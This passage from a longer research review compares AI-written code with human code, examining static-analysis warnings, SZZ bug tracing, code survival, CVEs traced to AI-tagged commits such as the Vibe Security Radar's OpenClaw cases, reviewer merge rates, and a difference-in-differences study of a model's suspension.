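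The most common security warning in the study (8,677 cases, 38% of the total) was for JavaScript code that builds file paths with two standard functions. Such code is dangerous only if an attacker can control part of the path. A tool whose users write many programs that handle files could therefore have a high count of security warnings without writing less secure code.

SonarQube makes this distinction explicit by separating vulnerabilities from "security hotspots", which are places that a person should review. It found 83 new hotspots and no vulnerabilities in the 1,210 bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues studied. Similarly, *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) found that agents' changes increased the number of Bandit warnings in 4.7% of files, but these warnings mainly flagged risky habits, not severe flaws.

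*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested how well warnings predict real weaknesses. In one test, the researchers ran attacks against small web applications written by models. Of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 41.0% were exploitable, compared with 38.6% of those with a warning, so a warning did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. The most common warning was about a network setting that the task required.

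Analysers also miss many weaknesses. In a second experiment, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model, but the analysers gave warnings for only 4% to 6% of the insecure ones. A model's programs could therefore get very few warnings and still be mostly insecure.

The same problem appears in human-written code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) describes a test of Semgrep on C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities and on code in which developers had fixed them. Semgrep gave warnings for 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones.

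Warnings can be much more accurate when the analyser and the task match closely. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), the researchers read 40 AI-generated programs and agreed with CodeQL on 37. The tasks came from a benchmark built around the particular weaknesses that CodeQL looked for. A scan of thousands of unrelated projects lacks this close match. Published vulnerabilities are stronger evidence of harm than warnings, but there are far fewer of them.

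AI tools can use the analysers too, which complicates comparisons over time. Lunghi and colleagues tried several ways of giving the warnings to models to help them improve their code. On tasks chosen because they tend to trigger warnings, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. But security, assessed separately by an AI judge that the researchers had checked against human experts, improved significantly in only two. If a coding tool starts running Semgrep before each commit, its measured rate of security issues could fall sharply even if its code is no harder to attack.

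## Bug fixes, reverts and survival of tagged code

Static-analysis warnings flag code that may cause trouble, while a project's later history shows whether developers fixed the code, reverted it or left it unchanged after merging it. Researchers can measure each outcome.

### Tracing a fix to its cause

SZZ, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, traces a bug fix back to the commit that introduced the bug. It first finds fixes, usually by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or "crash". For each line that a fix changed or deleted, it then finds the most recent earlier commit that changed the line and marks that commit as the source of the bug.

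The invented history below is for a file that calculates shipping costs.

| Date | Who made the commit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Developer | Makes shipping free with `if total > 50` |
| 10 April | Claude, according to the trailer | Changes the line to `if total - discount > 50` |
| 2 May | Developer | Adds a gift-wrapping function at the end of the file |
| 20 June | Developer | "Fix crash when there is no discount": changes the line to `if total - (discount or 0) > 50` |

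The April code crashes on any order without a discount. SZZ identifies the June commit as a fix, looks up the line it changed and correctly traces the bug to the April commit. A coarser version of the method ignores lines and attributes the bug to whichever commit last changed the file before the fix. Here that is the gift-wrapping commit, so Claude's defect would count against the developer.

Line-level tracing can fail too. If the developer had renamed `total` throughout the file on 2 May, SZZ would have traced the bug to the renaming. If the fix had only added a new line, SZZ would have had no old line to trace. A keyword search would probably have missed a fix called "Handle orders without a discount". All versions of SZZ miss bugs that nobody has fixed.

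*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises earlier research on how common such errors are. SZZ's output changes for 6% to 13% of bug fixes when git uses a different algorithm to compare files. In 75% to 91% of cases, line-level tracing finds the commit that introduced a piece of code. In one widely cited study, 36% of the commits that keywords identified as bug fixes were something else.

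### Reverts and surviving lines

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Git's `revert` command puts the identifier of the undone commit in the new commit's message, so researchers can usually match the two. But developers often repair a faulty commit instead of reverting it, as in the shipping example, and they sometimes revert sound code because a feature isn't ready for release. A low revert rate is therefore weak evidence that code has few defects.

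Survival is the time a line or file stays in the project before someone changes or deletes it. Interest in this measure grew after GitClear, a code-analytics company, reported that developers were rewriting more lines within two weeks of writing them as AI assistants spread. Researchers can measure survival without identifying bug fixes, but a repair, a new feature and a formatting change all count the same. Broken code can also survive indefinitely if the project is abandoned.

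### Ratios for three coding agents

Khosravani and Mockus used the commits from their census to compare three agents with human developers in the same projects. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the agent did better than the human developers.

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Revert ratio | SZZ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 | 0.38 |
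| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The paper suggests that OpenHands has a higher revert rate because people often use it in new projects, where experimental commits are common. But the human commits come from the same projects, so this would explain the difference only if people give the agent the more experimental tasks. The paper also doesn't explain how it matched reverts to the commits they undid. If it counted commits with "revert" in the message, the figures would measure how often an agent undoes work, not how often someone undoes the agent's work.

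The SZZ ratio uses the coarser, file-level method. For each human bug fix, Khosravani and Mockus checked whether an AI made the last commit to the file before the fix. They divided the share of fixes where it did by the AI's share of all commits in the project. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits but made the last commit before only 10% of the fixes, its ratio would be 0.33. Khosravani and Mockus interpret the low ratios as evidence that AI commits do not introduce more defects than human ones.

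They also call this their weakest evidence on quality, because their archive lacks many recent commits. In the shipping example, if the archive lacked both the April and May commits, the fix would appear to follow the developer's March commit. Missing commits also lower the agent's measured share of the project, so it is hard to tell whether the gaps raise or lower the ratio.

Two features of the definition probably make the ratio too low. First, it counts fixes from before the project adopted the agent, which no AI commit could have preceded. Suppose people made a project's first 800 commits, and after the project adopted an agent, people and the agent made 100 each. If 40% of the human commits were fixes, there would be 320 fixes before adoption and 40 after. If an AI commit preceded half of the later fixes, matching the agent's share of commits since adoption, AI commits would have preceded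 20 of the 360 fixes, or 5.6%. The agent made 10% of all commits, so its ratio would be 0.56 even though its code was no safer than the human code.

The ratio also leaves out the many bug fixes made by AI agents. Bug-fix keywords appeared in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted fixes by both people and agents within 30 days of a pull request. According to Rahman and colleagues, the paper found that the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones, and that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes.

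If agents' code needed 1.62 times as many fixes as human code, but people made only 30.4% of those fixes, a count of human fixes alone would give 0.49 times the human rate. Agents' code would then look about twice as safe despite needing more repairs. The 0.49 figure is close to the SZZ ratios in the table, but this rough calculation treats odds as rates and assumes that people make all the fixes to human code.

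Khosravani and Mockus checked their file-level method against line-level SZZ on 357 pairs, each consisting of a human fix and a file. The methods agreed 99% of the time on whether the earlier commit was by an AI or a person. This is weak support for the file-level method because line-level SZZ traced only 1.1% of the pairs, about four, to an AI. Labeling every earlier commit as human would also have given 99% agreement.

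Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) also used SZZ in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* and found that a smaller share of commits introduced bugs in agents' pull requests than in human ones. They too identified fixes by keyword, which is one of the main weaknesses of both results.

### Newer code has had less time to fail

Every measure in this section depends on how long ago the code was merged. In the data that Rahman and colleagues analysed, developers had changed 9.6% of human-written lines within 30 days of merging them and 25.0% by the end of the study, at least five months after the merge.

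As with counts of known defects, this favours newer models. Suppose people change two models' code at this same human rate, but a study ends when the older model's code is several months old and the newer model's was merged only 30 days ago. The study would find changes to 25.0% of the older model's lines and 9.6% of the newer model's, so the newer model would look 2.6 times as good.

Survival analysis corrects for this by counting each line only for as long as researchers could observe it. Suppose 100 lines are five months old and another 100 are one month old. In their first month, developers change 10 lines from each group, so 90% of the 200 survive. After that, researchers can observe only the 90 remaining older lines. If developers change 18 of those by the fifth month, 80% survive. The estimated five-month survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the 38 changed lines among all 200 would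 have given 81%.

The correction can't show what will happen to the newer lines later, so a one-month comparison of a new model with an old one could rank them wrongly. After 30 days, people had changed a slightly larger share of the agents' lines than of the human ones. The order reversed after 45 to 60 days, although the differences were too uncertain to establish a real effect.

Requiring a long follow-up period creates a different problem, because it removes recent code from the study. When Rahman and colleagues kept only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, they lost 61.7% of Devin's lines. Devin's code had looked slightly more durable than human code, but after this restriction it looked much less durable. The result was almost the same when they followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, so the change came from the code they had dropped rather than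 the longer follow-up.

### Does AI-written code last longer?

In their first study of survival, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same three researchers followed the lines added by 2,802 merged pull requests from AIDev, in 215 repositories, until the end of 2025. They reported hazard ratios, which compare how likely two groups of lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio of 0.8 means that an agent's line is 20% less likely to change than a human's.

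When they compared code within the same repositories and gave every pull request equal weight, the ratio was 0.83, so agents' code lasted longer. The ratio was 0.76 for the agents they call human-supervised (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined). For Devin it was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference. When they gave every line equal weight instead, none of the differences was statistically significant.

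They also checked who wrote the changes in a sample of 325 agent pull requests. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67.1%, the agent and a person each made some in 21.8%, and a person made them all in 6.2%. Authorship was unclear in the rest.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tested 88 combinations of nine measurement choices to see whether the verdict would hold. The table shows how some of these choices changed the hazard ratios. Every row except the last compares code across all the repositories.

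| Measurement choice | Human-supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Every pull request counts equally | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Every block of added lines counts equally | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Lines count equally, including bundled and generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Lines count equally, at least eight months of follow-up | Too few pull requests | 1.70 |
| Lines count equally, within the same repository | 0.81 | 1.06 |

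Devin's result reverses depending on the unit counted. Developers changed only 4.8% of the 36,537 lines in one pull request, which contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines. That pull request strongly affects a count of lines but has little effect on a count of pull requests or blocks. Removing it raised Devin's line-based ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

Bundled and generated files, by contrast, made human code look short-lived. Nearly all the lines in these files came from human pull requests, and most were in a single file. When a project regenerates such a file, every line counts as changed. Including these files raised the share of human lines that had changed from 25.0% to 46.5%.

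Results also depend on how researchers track a line. Some look for it at its original line number, but inserting a line at the top of a file moves everything below. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 98.7% for a method that follows the line itself.

The method of calculating uncertainty affected Devin's result more than any other choice. One commit changed 128 of Devin's lines, mostly to correct their formatting. Treating every line as independent would count this as 128 pieces of evidence, although it was one decision by one project. Under that assumption, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, it did so in only three, no more than they would expect by chance.

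None of the comparisons within repositories found a significant difference between Devin's code and human code. Only 31 repositories contained both, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more. Devin's code could still be considerably better or worse than human code.

The result for human-supervised agents is more reliable. Of its 44 hazard ratios, 42 were below 1, and in 24 of the comparisons the agents' code lasted significantly longer. Copilot accounts for most of this result, with a ratio of 0.65 in the repositories it shared with human developers. The study provides almost no evidence about Claude Code, the one tool that names its model by default. Its ratio was 0.93, based on just 31 pull requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.95.

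Differences between repositories help explain why studies disagree about Claude Code. Popescu and colleagues found that its lines were less likely than human ones to survive the first three weeks, while Kraishan found that it had the fewest follow-up changes of any agent. When Rahman and colleagues applied both designs to their own data and compared code within the same repositories, Claude Code no longer differed significantly from human developers in either analysis.

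They also had three language models classify 5,303 later commits by why developers changed the code, and corrected the results using commits that a researcher had labelled by hand. About 24% of the changes fixed a defect, whether the original code came from human-supervised agents, Devin or people. The models' labels matched the researcher's about as well as a second person's did, and much better than those from keyword rules. This result is better evidence about defects than the survival times are, but it compares the share of changes that fixed a defect, not the number of defects per line.

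Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents mostly fix their own work, but it counted only verified fixes, while Rahman and colleagues counted all changes. Both findings could be true if, for example, agents make most of the early repairs and people make most of the later changes.

The human comparison group included work by automated accounts and AI tools. Rahman and colleagues audited 200 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and estimated that automated accounts, mostly programs that update a project's dependencies, had made 21.0%. Another 5.5% contained evidence that an AI tool had written the code or the description, close to Ghaleb's 5.0%.

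The automated accounts wrote 676 of the 378,756 lines counted as human, so removing them hardly affected the results. They would matter far more in a study that counted pull requests, because such a study would partly be comparing coding agents with update programs. To allow for hidden AI code, Rahman and colleagues assumed it made up between 2.8% and 8.9% of the human lines. Both groups of agents still had ratios below 1 in the comparison across repositories.

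### Commits that blame an AI

Some developers say in a commit message that they are fixing an AI's mistake. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) searched for such messages in a record of public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025. A message had to contain a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase such as "caused by" and the name of one of 17 AI tools, all close together. For example, "Fixed bug introduced by Copilot" would match.

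The search found 914 candidates. Two researchers read each one independently, and two others resolved any disagreements. They confirmed 230 and rejected 485 as false matches; 68 were duplicates and 131 were no longer accessible. Only about a third of the distinct, accessible commits were genuine, even though the search was narrow. Many false matches were ambiguously worded. For example, "Fix bugs by Cursor" could mean that Cursor had caused the bugs or found them. The researchers rejected such cases unless they could determine the meaning from the repository.

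Many of the faults were basic. In 58 of the confirmed commits, developers repaired code that would not build or had invalid syntax, paths or names. Fifteen involved a function or attribute that did not exist. Developers also fixed faulty logic in 27 commits, mishandled data in 26 and misuse of other software's functions in 24. A commit could belong to several categories.

Other faults were harder to see. When Copilot updated a project's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it gave the correct version number but invented the checksum used to verify the download, so the script would have rejected the genuine file. In another project, Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason.

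Tufano and colleagues also analysed developers' conversations with ChatGPT and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. Fundamentally wrong algorithms appeared in 54 of the ChatGPT exchanges but only seven of the commits, probably because developers rarely commit code whose whole approach has visibly failed. Commit histories therefore underrepresent some of models' worst mistakes.

The 230 commits can show what kinds of fault occur, but not how often. The search misses every repair whose author didn't mention AI, and there is no count of the AI-written code that the faults came from. Even if Claude Code had caused all 230 faults, that would be one fault per 3,700 of its commits in Khosravani and Mockus's October 2025 snapshot, whereas Liu and colleagues' static analysis found a correctness issue in about one tagged commit in 180. The messages also usually name a tool but not a model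 version.

Researchers could still use these commits to estimate coverage by tracing each fix back to the faulty commit and checking whether it had a tag. This would provide a rare sample of AI-written code identified without the tag, although developers who name an AI in a fix may also be unusually likely to have tagged the original commit.

### Agreement and conflict with static analysis

Xia and Miller provide the most direct comparison because they applied both approaches to the same 182 repositories. They found slightly more security warnings per changed line in tagged commits than in human ones. After the merge, tagged lines lasted about as long as human lines, but their hazard ratio for changes that fixed a defect was 1.49. The warnings and the hazard ratio both suggest that the tagged code was somewhat worse.

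The result for defect fixes is less certain. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, they got a ratio of 0.68 by identifying fixes mainly with keywords and 1.37 by using language models. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1.

Khosravani and Mockus's SZZ ratios conflict with the static analysis but are not a good reason to doubt it, because they leave out fixes by agents and include fixes from before the agents arrived. *Who Finishes the Job?* counts fixes by both agents and humans over an equal period and, like Xia and Miller, finds that agents' code needs more repair.

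The two approaches also find some of the same mistakes. Most of the correctness issues that Liu and colleagues found were undefined names, and the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study often had to repair the same fault. But an analyser would be unlikely to flag the invented checksum or the sorted poll, because both are valid code. Most of the analyser's warnings were for code smells, which developers may never repair.

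Code can also survive for a long time with unfixed issues, as some of the code that Liu and colleagues tracked did. If Copilot's lines do last longer than human-written ones, any unnoticed flaws in them will last longer too.

Code history is least informative about security. None of the eight main categories in *AI-Generated Code Issues* is for security flaws, and a vulnerability can remain in working code for years without causing a crash, a revert or a fix.

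## Published vulnerabilities traced to tagged commits

When someone finds a vulnerability in public software, the project or a security database often publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Many advisories have a CVE number. *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), searches advisories for flaws that AI tools introduced.

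### From an advisory to an AI tag

The radar collects advisories from several public databases, including GitHub's and the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. Many advisories link to the fix. When an advisory doesn't, the radar searches GitHub for commits that mention its number.

The software then uses a language model to pick out the files in the fix that matter to the vulnerability, so that unrelated edits don't lead to the wrong commit. It traces the lines changed in those files back to the commit that last touched them, as SZZ does for ordinary bugs. If the trace ends at a squash merge, the software requests the original commits from GitHub, since they may still have the tags that the merge dropped.

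The next step is to check those commits for signs of AI tools. The method page of the Vibe Security Radar lists 40 tools, which the software recognises by co-author trailers, bot email addresses and standard phrases. The software ignores automated accounts that only update dependencies or run tests.

Finally, a language model judges whether the tagged commit caused the vulnerability. According to the method page, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, first works out the cause of the flaw and then assesses each tagged commit. The README of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* describes a more thorough check, in which an AI agent can use git tools up to 50 times per case. The dashboard lists GPT-5.4 as the verifier of its ten most recent entries. The team seems to have changed the method over time, so the cases may not all have had the same check.

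One of those entries, CVE-2026-22171, is a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can connect to chat services. OpenClaw downloaded files from the workplace messaging app Feishu, which supplied a key to identify each file. It put that key straight into the path for a temporary copy. In simplified form, the key `photo1` would give the path `/tmp/photo1`, but `../home/dana/notes.txt` would give `/tmp/../home/dana/notes.txt`. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so OpenClaw would write to a file in Dana's home folder. An attacker who controlled the keys could write files wherever OpenClaw had permission to.

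| Step | Result for CVE-2026-22171 |
|---|---|
| Advisory | OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.19 have the flaw |
| Fix | A change released by version 2026.2.19 |
| Flawed code | The code in `extensions/feishu/src/media.ts` that builds the path |
| AI tag | Claude Code |
| Verdict | GPT-5.4 confirmed the link |

The dashboard's table doesn't identify the fixing commit or the faulty one, so anyone checking the verdict has to find them again.

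This flaw suits line tracing because the dangerous code was there for the fix to change. Many security flaws are missing checks, and a fix that only adds a check leaves no old line to trace. In CVE-2026-31990, also in OpenClaw, the program failed to check whether a file's destination was a link to somewhere outside the permitted folder. The radar did link this flaw to Claude Code, but it probably misses others like it.

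According to the README, the investigating agent has to decide whether AI-written code "helped" cause the vulnerability, so a person may have caused part of it even in a "confirmed" case. The README describes the total as a strict lower bound, which is true only if none of the verdicts are wrong. It lists a precision of about 80% for an early screening step, but neither description includes an error rate for the final verdicts.

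### The count up to March 2026

The radar covers advisories published since 1 May 2025. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports roughly 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, a total of 74. Of these, 14 were critical and 25 high-severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the 2026 monthly figures as 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March.

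The March figure covers an incomplete month. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* puts the total at 74 as of 20 March. The dashboard listed 78 by 24 March.

More AI-written code probably explains part of the rise, but people were also publishing far more advisories of every kind. In GitHub's database, Segal and colleagues counted at most 422 reviewed advisories in any month of 2025, and between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. As with the Linux kernel's bug fixes, searching harder finds more flaws even in unchanged code. The radar uses additional databases, so dividing its monthly counts by GitHub's totals would not correct for the overall increase.

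The cases also vary widely in seriousness, though each counts once in the total. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL only with physical access to certain small processors. Another flaw, in a program called Anchorr, lets an ordinary Discord user steal all of the program's stored secrets.

Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates that the true number is five to ten times as high, roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. Zhao bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had removed most of the tags, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases there.

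If AI had caused all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws, that project's figures alone would give a factor of 15. But OpenClaw is an extreme example, and the factor for other projects could be much lower. If AI caused all 300 and the radar missed nothing in other projects, adding the other 54 confirmed cases would bring the total to 354. That is 4.8 times the confirmed count, so a single project could account for nearly all of the lower estimate.

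Cases can also go missing because only 24% of the advisories on the dashboard had a usable fix. If AI caused the same share of the other 76%, the count would rise from 78 to 325, even before allowing for missing tags. Zhao's explanation doesn't separate this cause from removed tags. The estimate is a reasonable warning that the count is far too low, but it can't correct the count for a particular tool, because some tools leave many more tags than others.

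### What share of vulnerabilities is that?

The dashboard's 78 confirmed cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories the team had scanned. This percentage is misleadingly low because the radar can link an advisory to an AI tool only after finding a fix. About 11,240 advisories had one, and the confirmed cases are 0.7% of those. The 0.7% covers only cases where the radar found both a tag and a causal link, and the remaining advisories include flaws in untagged AI code.

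Zhao told The Register that Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, about six times the 0.7%. This gap may not mean that AI code causes fewer vulnerabilities than its share of commits would suggest. Zhao rejects a similar comparison, based on all the advisories, and attributes the low count to "detection blind spots".

The comparison also depends on the age of the flawed code. The 4% describes recent commits, while the advisories cover flaws that developers may have introduced many years ago. Suppose 10% of the traceable flaws date from a period when AI tools made 4% of commits, and the rest predate those tools. If AI commits were as risky as human ones, they would account for 4% of that 10%, or 0.4% of all traceable flaws. The observed 0.7% would then make AI commits look about 1.7 times as risky as average. If half of the flaws were recent, the expected share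 would be 2%, and AI commits would look about a third as risky as average.

The two percentages also cover different projects. Public commits on GitHub include homework, experiments and abandoned programs, which are unlikely to have an advisory. A tool that people mostly use for such projects could have a large share of commits and few published vulnerabilities, however insecure its code was.

Even among serious projects, the number of advisories depends on how closely security researchers examine the code. Most of the repositories that Segal and colleagues linked to reviewed advisories had just one, while OpenClaw had 629 by September 2026. OpenClaw accounts for about 20 of the radar's 74 cases and five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard. All five are attributed to Claude Code. If security researchers had ignored OpenClaw, Claude Code's count would have been much lower, even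 though its code would have been no better.

Researchers may also find vulnerabilities in batches. Zhao argues that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so someone who finds one flawed pattern can search thousands of repositories for it. A single researcher could then add dozens of cases to one model's count in a few weeks. Treating those cases as independent would make the count look more precise than it is.

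### Tools, not models

Of the 35 cases in March, The Register attributes 27 to Claude Code, four to Copilot, two to Devin, and one each to Cursor and a tool called Aether. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. "Always" is too strong, since users can turn the trailer off, but this difference could easily reverse the ranking. For example, if tagged commits contained 80% of the vulnerabilities Claude Code caused but only 10% of those Copilot caused, the actual totals would be about 34 for Claude Code and 40 for Copilot.

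Claude Code's wide use also raises its vulnerability count. The Register cites a tracking site's estimate that the tool added more than 30.7 billion lines to public repositories in 90 days. Dividing the March cases by that number would not give a valid rate, because most flaws in code that new would still be undiscovered, and some of the March cases may come from older code.

The radar's method page lists tools, and its dashboard gives the tool for each case, but the radar doesn't report model versions. The only model it names beside a case is the one that checked the verdict. A researcher could recover many of the Claude versions from the trailers on the faulty commits, but few of the models behind the Copilot, Cursor and Devin cases. Splitting Claude Code's 27 cases from March among several versions would also leave very few for each.

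### AI in the fixes

Advisories mostly cite the commit that repaired the flaw, so an AI tag on a cited commit suggests that AI helped with the repair. Segal and colleagues studied these commits and found 448 advisories that cited at least one with an explicit AI credit. Treating these commits as the causes of the vulnerabilities would attribute flaws to the models that helped fix them.

To avoid false links, the team required an advisory to include the commit's full identifier, because a shortened one can match more than one commit. The repository also had to match, since forks contain copies of the same commits. This second rule excluded 11 matches, mostly because a project had moved or changed its name, or because the advisory cited a personal fork.

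The rules for tags were also narrow. A co-author trailer had to be on its own line and contain a tool's name as a whole word, a known bot name or one of a few official addresses. An author's name counted only if it exactly matched a known bot account. The team separately reported another 21 advisories that cited a commit adding an AI configuration or instruction file but not crediting an AI. The manual check still removed 29 of the 498 linked advisories, all because of the two contributors named Devin.

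The check did not establish what each cited commit changed. Some advisories cite a commit that adds a test, makes a release or copies the fix to an older version, so the AI may not have worked on the original fix.

Counting both groups, the share of reviewed advisories with signs of AI rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. It was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September. Claude appeared in 306 of the 448 advisories with an explicit credit, followed by Copilot with 57 and Cursor with 42. As with the radar, these numbers depend on tagging habits as well as how much each tool is used.

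The flaws that AI helped repair were about as severe as others published in the same months, but the types differed. About 11% allowed server-side request forgery, compared with 5% of other advisories. In this attack, an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach. Missing authentication was also more than twice as common, while cross-site scripting, which lets attackers run their own code in other people's browsers, was half as common.

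Georgia Tech lists request forgery and authentication bypass among the flaws that AI introduced, so the same projects may be using AI both to write code and to fix it. Segal and colleagues didn't test this and caution that the pattern may reflect the kinds of project that adopted AI early. Tracing each AI-assisted fix back to the faulty commit, as the radar does, would show how often a tool was used to fix flaws it had introduced.

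In their data, when a project published its own advisory on GitHub, the median wait for GitHub's review rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. These figures include only advisories that GitHub had already reviewed, so the full delay was probably longer. A study limited to reviewed advisories will therefore miss many of the latest vulnerabilities, and models released shortly before the study ends will look safer than they are.

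### How reviewers treat security changes

Reviewers stop some flaws before they reach users and lead to an advisory. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined how often reviewers accept security-related work by AI agents. The team searched 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev for security terms and read the 2,598 matches, of which only 1,293 were about security. Words such as "patch" and "token" produced many of the false matches.

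These pull requests were attempts to improve security, and included new login features and configuration changes as well as repairs. The table shows the share that reviewers merged, excluding pull requests that were still open.

| Author | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% |
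| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| All five agents | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| People | 79.2% | 83.5% |

The merge rate for the agents' pull requests was 15.8 percentage points lower for security work than for other work. The gap was 4.3 points for people working in some of the same repositories. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary of security changes by AI agents.

Most of the difference seems to come from the mix of agents. Codex, which has the highest merge rates, made 65% of all pull requests but only about 22% of the security-related ones. If the other pull requests had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the security-related ones, their merge rate would have been about 65% and the gap about 3.6 points, slightly smaller than the gap for people. Claude Code's gap is much larger, but it made fewer than 70 security-related pull requests.

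The size of the change matters too. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions. In the short and medium groups, reviewers merged 84% to 86% of both security-related and other pull requests. In the long group, they merged 53% of the security-related pull requests and 60% of the others. Three-quarters of the security-related pull requests were in the long group. The median description of a security-related pull request was 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code, so Codex's merge rate may be high because it did smaller jobs.

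Reviewers took longer to decide on security-related pull requests, with a median of 3.9 hours compared with about seven minutes for other agent pull requests. The mix of agents exaggerates this difference, because half of Codex's non-security pull requests closed within about a minute. For Devin alone, the median was 23.8 hours for security-related pull requests and 7.7 hours for others. Security-related pull requests also received more than twice as many comments on average, so some of the extra time went into discussion.

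A merge is not evidence that a change was secure. Titles and descriptions predicted rejection only moderately well, and security terms in the title made little difference. Security-related changes can also introduce new warnings. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 Semgrep findings across 675 of these changes.

Rejecting pull requests still affects a tool's count of published vulnerabilities, because flawed code that never enters a project can't lead to a CVE there. Reviewers rejected about half of Copilot's security-related pull requests, and nobody knows how many of those would have introduced a vulnerability. Claude Code's direct commits may not go through a pull request, so reviewers have less chance to stop its mistakes before they reach the main history.

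## Comparisons between named models

Studies of tagged code usually compare coding tools with each other or with people. Comparing models is harder because developers choose which model to use and may give a new one different work. If they save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, its code could have more defects than a weaker model's, even if it would do better on the same tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the model names in tags to study a period when developers suddenly lost access to their chosen model.

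### The 19 days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Users could still choose any of the company's other models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Most switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in the style of SWE-bench, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

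Hua searched GitHub for pull requests whose descriptions included Claude Code's co-author line with a model's name. The search found 297 developers who named Fable 5 during its first three days and, for comparison, 8,908 who named Opus 4.8 between 26 May and 15 July but never Fable 5. In the first group, 82.3% of the tagged pull requests named Fable 5 while it was first available. That share fell to 0.9% while the model was suspended and recovered to only 26.9% afterwards.

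The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Merge rates can change for reasons that affect everyone, such as a holiday, so Hua used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group. Suppose the merge rate of Fable 5 users fell from 94% with the model to 91% without it, while other developers' rate fell from 93% to 92% over the same days. Of the 3 percentage point drop among Fable 5 users, 1 point was probably due to something that affected everyone, so the estimated effect of Fable 5 is the remaining 2 points.

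Hua's equation does this for every developer and day at once:

merged(*i*, *t*) = α(*i*) + γ(*t*) + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + error

The left side is 1 if someone merged developer *i*'s pull request from day *t* within seven days, and 0 if not. α(*i*) accounts for the developer's usual merge rate, and γ(*t*) for anything that affected all developers that day. P0 is 1 for Fable 5 users' pull requests from the two weeks before the release, P1 for those from the three days of access, and P3 for those from 2 to 15 July, after access returned. Each is 0 otherwise. The suspension is the baseline, so it has no term, and β₁ and β₃ measure how much higher the merge rate was when these developers had Fable 5 than during the suspension. Hua's estimate is the average of the two, (β₁ + β₃) ÷ 2.

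The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so access may have made no difference. Because developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for everything, Hua also estimated the effect for pull requests that used it, which was +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

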